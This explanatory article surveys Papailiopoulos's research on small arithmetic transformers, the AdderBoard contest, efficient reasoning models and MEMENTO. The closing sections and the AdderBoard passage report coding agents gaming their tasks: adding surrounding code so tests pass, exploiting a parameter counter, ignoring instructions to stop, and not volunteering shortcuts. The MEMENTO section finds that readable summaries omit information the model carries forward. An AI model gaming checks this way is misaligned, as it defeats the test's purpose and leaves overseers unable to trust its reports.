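In small experiments, researchers can train a model from scratch on data they fully know, change one thing and repeat the test, which is impractical with a large language model. They can also examine the trained model in detail. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) worked out how a one-layer model adds. It handles the digits in parallel, with different methods for different positions. They could also explain why it did badly on a rare kind of problem.

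The evidence is mixed on how far such findings carry over to larger, pretrained models. In 2023 Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, which was much larger than their own models, on 1,000 examples of each format. The largest version scored 34% on plain addition, 81% with reversed answers and 99.5% with detailed working, the same order as in the small model. For subtraction, however, reversing the answer lowered its score from 85% to 66%. They suspected that GPT-3, unlike a model trained from scratch, had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers.

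Prior training on text can also help. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, on addition and mazes. The more text a version had already seen, the better it did on problems longer than those it was fine-tuned on. In the self-improvement experiments, a Llama model with three billion parameters likewise extrapolated further than a one-billion-parameter version.

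The small models are therefore better evidence of what a data format or training method can achieve than of the limits of current large models. The 2023 failures, for example, came from a model trained only on short sums.

### AdderBoard

In 2026 Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to each train the smallest transformer they could that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters. Codex produced one with 1,644 parameters and 99.04% accuracy, which was smaller partly because it treated pairs of digits as single tokens. Papailiopoulos then opened the challenge to the public as a contest called AdderBoard.

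Entries must pass a test of 10,000 random sums. The model must have at least one attention layer and write its answer one token at a time, with each token fed back in. The surrounding code must be general enough to run a model for a different task, so it cannot pair up the digits or track the carry itself.

The contest has two categories. In one, a general-purpose training method must find the parameters from data, and in the other, entrants may set them by hand. As with the looped transformer, a hand-coded entry proves only that a network of that size can represent addition, while a trained entry shows that a learning method can find a solution.

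In the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the smallest trained model had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded model had 10, both with 100% accuracy. The 62-parameter model saves space by using the same numbers for several purposes and by placing the ten digits along an arc described by three parameters, instead of storing separate values for each digit. *57 Parameters Is All You Need* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes an even smaller trained model. Several entrants had earlier seen accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but that limit evidently came from their designs and training methods.

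At these sizes, the ranking depends heavily on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the model uses it in several places, and it does not count fixed codes for position. These codes can handle much of the task of addition. In two 10-digit numbers separated by a plus sign, digits with the same place value are 11 positions apart, so a wave that repeats every 11 positions gives them the same code without adding to the parameter count.

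The entrant alexlitz, whose hand-coded model appears on the leaderboard with 36 parameters, explains in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* how the parameter count depends on what is included. Counting every nonzero number gives 95. Leaving out identity matrices, which pass values through unchanged, gives 36, and a version with different position codes might need only about 12 if the digits' representations were not counted. Alexlitz also doubted that training could find the hand-coded solution, which relies on unusually high numerical precision. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with stricter rules, which according to its *About the Addition Competition* also count parameters that training leaves fixed and most other numbers stored in the model.

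There is a similar disagreement over what counts as a transformer. In February 2026, Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* replaced attention with convolution, which combines each position with its near neighbours. AdderBoard's rules exclude such a model. Liu admitted that it might be "a bit cheating", but argued that a good researcher or AI agent should look for better architectures, not only adjust a given one. He also noted that the 99% threshold allows shortcuts, since a method that failed only on three carries in a row would still get about 99.5% of sums right.

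The smallest model reported since then has five parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed the model in October, in eight minutes and for $1.05, and that the model passed all 10,010 of the contest's test sums. It uses a position code that repeats every 11 places. Ganesan gives the previous best as six parameters, which he marks as disputed, or 10 under a strict count. AdderBoard's test program measures accuracy but does not determine how parameters should be counted. In the next session, Ganesan's agent exploited the parameter counter instead of finding a better model.

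## Reasoning models and AI-assisted research at Microsoft

In April 2025 Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. Papailiopoulos co-wrote its technical report, which lists more than 20 authors alphabetically. The team started from Phi-4, an earlier Microsoft model, and fine-tuned it on about 1.4 million prompts with worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose prompts near the limit of what Phi-4 could handle. A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also went through a short phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Both versions outperformed a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters on many reasoning tests and came close to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

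The "plus" version was more accurate, but it wrote about 50% more tokens per answer. Longer answers take more time because a model generates tokens one at a time, and more memory because it keeps its internal representations of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. In their next papers, Papailiopoulos and his Microsoft colleagues look for ways to reduce both.

### Training on the shorter answers

Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus with GRPO, a common method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Answers tend to grow longer during this training, and much of the added text is repetition.

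In August 2025 Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, proposed a remedy in *Sample More to Think Less*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. Their method, Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), has the model write a larger group of answers but trains it on only some of them. One version keeps the shortest answers. Another keeps those with the highest score per token, so a correct answer of 2,000 tokens ranks above a correct one of 8,000. Among the answers kept, correct ones still score higher than wrong ones, so training does not reward short wrong answers.

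On Phi-4-reasoning, keeping the shortest answers removed 46–71% of the length that GRPO had added, and selecting by score per token removed 71–85%. Accuracy stayed about the same. For example, if GRPO lengthened the average answer from 10,000 to 14,000 tokens, removing 80% of the increase would bring it down to 10,800. The method needs more computation during training, which happens once, but less for every later answer.

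### Why reasoning models loop

Some answers are long because the model is stuck repeating itself. Pipis, Garg and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, studied this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, published in December 2025 and presented at the ICML conference in 2026. Models often looped at low temperature settings, where they nearly always pick the most probable next token. Larger models looped less. Models trained on the output of a stronger model looped often, even when the stronger one rarely did, which suggested they had learned its behaviour imperfectly.

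The team then trained transformers on an artificial task of moving through a graph, and found two ways that imperfect learning leads to loops. In the first, the step that makes progress is hard to learn, but a step that leads back is easy. Suppose the training examples go forward 80% of the time and back 20%, and the model has not learned which of ten forward steps is right. It gives each forward step 8%, so going back is the most probable single step. At low temperature, the model will choose it every time. In the second, transformers tend to repeat their errors. Even when no step was hard to learn, a model that wrongly favored a step at one point was likely to favor it again later.

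Raising the temperature breaks many loops by making the model's choices more random, but it does not correct the underlying errors, and the answers remained much longer than necessary. The team called a higher temperature a stopgap and discussed changes to training instead.

### MEMENTO

A third approach is to let the model write a long chain of thought but keep only a little of it in memory. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The summary records the conclusions, values and decisions that later steps will need. The software running the model then deletes the block from the KV cache, and the model continues with only the problem, the earlier summaries and its current block. Memory use therefore rises during each block and drops at its end. All ten authors are at Microsoft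 Research, and Papailiopoulos and Vasilis Kontonis are the corresponding authors.

#### Making the training data

The team needed examples of reasoning in this form. They made them from 228,000 chains of thought in OpenThoughts, a public collection written by the model QwQ-32B. Just over half are about mathematics, and the rest are about science and programming. At first the team asked a strong language model to divide each chain in one go, which failed because it had to weigh too many possible divisions at once. They then split the task into steps:

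1. A program divides the text into sentences and keeps code and long equations whole. This leaves an average of 187 places to cut.
2. A language model scores each place from 0, in the middle of a calculation, to 3, at a major change of direction.
3. An algorithm chooses the cuts.
4. A language model summarises each block. A separate call to the model grades the summary out of 10 and lists what is missing, and any summary that scores below 8 goes back for revision.

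In the third step, the algorithm looks for the division with the highest value of

(sum of the scores at the cuts)/K − 0.5 × σ/μ

where K is the number of blocks, μ is their average length and σ is the standard deviation of their lengths. The second term penalises uneven blocks. For example, cutting a chain of 2,000 tokens in the middle, at a place with a score of 2, gives 2/2 − 0 = 1. Cutting it after 200 tokens, at a place with a score of 2.5, gives 2.5/2 − 0.5 × 800/1,000 = 0.85, so the algorithm prefers the middle.

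Revision raised the share of summaries that passed from 28% to 92%. In one example, a block set up a calculation of the probability that two basketball teams would be level after six games. The first summary included the goal and the home team's 60% chance of winning each game, but it only named the method. After feedback, it also included the formula, its starting value and how each game changes the probabilities. An average block has about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194, so a whole chain shrinks to roughly a sixth of its length.

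#### Training in two stages

In the first stage, the team fine-tuned each model on these examples with all the text visible, to teach it when to end a block and how to write a summary. In the second, they hid each block from the model once its summary was complete, so the summaries had to contain the information needed for the next steps. Models did worse when blocks were hidden from the start, while they were still learning the format. For models that could already reason, about 31,000 of the 228,000 examples were enough.

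#### Accuracy and memory

To separate the effect of the summaries from that of further training, the team also fine-tuned each model on the original OpenThoughts text, without blocks or summaries. The table below gives the average accuracy over five groups of tests in mathematics, science and programming, calculated from the team's results. The last column gives the peak KV cache size on competition mathematics before and after MEMENTO training.

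| Model | Original | Trained on original text | MEMENTO | Peak KV cache (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 2.71 → 1.08 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.9% | 3.06 → 1.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 3.67 → 1.74 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 65.4% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 4.21 → 3.43 |

For the first three models, peak memory fell by a factor of 2 to 3 on most tests. The reduction was much smaller for Olmo because most of its layers already attend to only the last 4,096 tokens.

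Some of the lost accuracy comes from the training data, because QwQ-32B, which wrote the examples, is often weaker than the models trained on them. In the blog post *Memento*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss "primarily" to this mismatch, but the averages only partly support this. Training on the original text explains about half of the loss for the two Qwen models and most of it for Olmo, but only about a tenth for Phi-4-reasoning.

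The MEMENTO versions could still solve nearly all the problems that the original models could, but less reliably. The team had each model make 64 attempts at every problem from three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. On average, the sets of problems that the original and MEMENTO versions solved at least once overlapped by 96.4%. On the 2026 problems, taking the most common of three answers was enough for the MEMENTO versions to match a single attempt by the original models.

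Reinforcement learning made single attempts by Qwen3-8B more reliable and raised its score on AIME 2026 from 57.3% to 64.9%, slightly below the original model's 66.8%. Because the training rewarded only correct answers, the model began to write fewer and longer blocks, which used more memory, and the team had to cap blocks at 7,000 tokens. Peak memory on competition mathematics rose to 1.48 GB, well below the original 2.71 GB. The reinforcement-learned model beat the model trained on the original text by about one point on average, although the latter had not received the same reinforcement learning.

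Lower memory use lets one graphics processor answer more requests at once. With 240 requests, Qwen3-8B with MEMENTO produced 4,290 tokens per second, 1.75 times the ordinary model's 2,447. It finished the batch only 1.58 times as fast, which suggests it wrote about 11% more text. On individual problems, the extra text can outweigh the memory savings. In one case, the MEMENTO model wrote three times as many tokens as the original and used twice as much total memory over time, although its peak memory was lower.

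#### What the summaries do not show

Other methods, such as InftyThink, also have a model summarise its reasoning, but then restart it from the summary text alone. The MEMENTO team considered this approach, which is much easier to program, but was concerned that a restart would discard useful information. A model can still see the whole block while it writes the summary, so the summary's entries in the KV cache depend on the block as well as on the summary's own words. MEMENTO keeps these entries in memory after the block is removed.

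The team tested whether this mattered by running the same trained Qwen3-8B model in two ways on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In the first, it ran normally. In the second, the software cleared the KV cache after each summary and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries, without the hidden blocks. In both cases, the model wrote each summary with the block in view. Accuracy fell from 66.1% in the first to 50.8% in the second.

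Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the KV entries carry significant information that is missing from the summaries. The drop may overstate how much information is missing, because the model had never trained with recomputed entries.

In a second experiment, the team looked for such information directly. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block and trained a small neural network to read its digits from the KV entries of the summaries. The summary of that block did not mention the passcode, but the network identified 65% of the digits with Qwen3-8B and 71% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 10% for guessing. It still identified 27% and 23% from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block had been deleted. It did no better than chance on a summary written before the passcode appeared.

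The leak appears to come from the transformer design. In a small transformer trained on artificial data, the leak stayed constant during training as the model got better at its task. The experiment shows that information about a deleted block survives, but not that the model uses that information when it reasons.

Together, the two experiments suggest that someone who reads only the summaries may miss information that affects the model's later steps. This is an inference, because the team measured accuracy and recoverable information, not how well people can follow the model's reasoning. The team presents readable summaries as an advantage over methods that compress reasoning into special tokens with no meaning in ordinary language. Unlike the visible text in an ordinary chain of thought, MEMENTO's summaries are not enough to recompute the model's KV cache exactly, so anyone who wants to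 check the model's reasoning also needs to save the deleted blocks.

The team tested MEMENTO on mathematics, science and programming problems that the model answers in a single response. They see more promise in using it with agents, which take many actions and can run out of room for their history. Each action and its result would form a natural block.

### Research with coding agents

Papailiopoulos has also written about using agents in his own research. In February 2026 Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted him as saying that he now had "something close to a magic box" for research questions. To find out whether an idea was worth pursuing, he used to run a rough test himself or ask a student to. Now he could use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a few days of computing to get a first answer with almost no human effort. He said he did not know what this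 would mean for research in the long term, and did not think anyone else knew yet.

His essay *Can You Train a Computer?* gives a detailed and more qualified account of one such project. It also explains why he began working on transformers. He received tenure in 2022 and felt he had done enough proofs about training algorithms and enough experiments on standard image data. He gave GPT-3 an odd mix of MATLAB and Python code, along with some riddles, and was struck by how often it answered correctly. A few weeks later, he told his group in Madison to drop their current work and switch to transformers.

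He first wanted to find out whether a transformer could be a computer. The looped transformer of 2023 showed that it could, but Giannou and Shashank Rajput had set its parameters by hand. He later asked a student to train a transformer to do the same thing. Training data was easy to produce because a short program can generate any number of correct single steps in SUBLEQ, a one-instruction language. They gave up after a couple of weeks without success.

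#### The agents' shortcuts

Papailiopoulos then gave the problem to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the agents that had built his first models for AdderBoard. The agents had to build a standard transformer that carries out one SUBLEQ instruction per pass, without putting the rules of SUBLEQ into the surrounding code. They could train the parameters or set them by hand. The model had to reach 99% accuracy on tests that included multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers.

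Both agents first tried ordinary training, which failed. Codex then added program code that decided when to jump to another instruction, fetched the required numbers from memory and rounded the results. Its model passed the tests, but mostly because of this code. Claude Code set the parameters by hand, as the rules allowed, but at first used a non-standard form of attention and did the subtraction in ordinary Python. When Papailiopoulos objected, it built a proper transformer that passed with four layers, compared with nine in the 2023 design.

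He called these shortcuts reward hacking, which means satisfying a test in a way that defeats its purpose. Telling Codex explicitly to stop taking them did not work. He expects both agents to take such shortcuts on hard problems if nobody supervises them and an easy one is available. He did not consider this malicious, because the agents described their shortcuts accurately when he asked, though they had not volunteered the information. This is thin evidence for his broader claim that agents do not deceive people who confront them, since it comes from two agents on one task.

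#### A trained computer

For a second attempt, Papailiopoulos gave the agents more guidance. He mostly told Codex to use a bigger model, train for longer or keep going. He twice stopped Claude Code from breaking the rules and also suggested ideas to it. The most important was to represent numbers as bytes, which cut the number of different tokens from about 65,000 to 256.

Claude Code then successfully trained a standard transformer with 4.9 million parameters to simulate a very small computer with 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. The transformer made no mistakes on about 3,700 single steps that it had not seen in training. Although it had trained only on single steps, it also passed more than 99.5% of about 800 tests of complete programs. It found the square root of 100 by carrying out 61 steps without an error.

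Training had been difficult partly because one step changes only two of the 33 numbers in the model's input, so a model that copies its input is about 94% accurate without having learned anything useful. Training succeeded when errors in the two changing positions counted 100 times as much as errors elsewhere. Almost all the remaining mistakes were in copying numbers that should have stayed the same.

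Papailiopoulos also concluded that width matters more than depth for this task, because a wide model with six layers did far better than a narrow one with twelve. But the wide model also had twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not show whether the improvement came from its width or its parameter count.

In this second attempt, Codex produced 27 versions in about 36 hours but never met the 99% target, and its model still relied on added code. It had also taken on a harder version of the problem, with numbers up to about eight million. Papailiopoulos wrote that, as a reviewer, he would reject any comparison of the two agents based on this experiment, and that Codex would probably have succeeded with the same help. By his account, Claude Code did all of the engineering and came up with some useful training ideas, while he and the agent set the overall direction together. He expects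 many researchers to work this way over the next few years.
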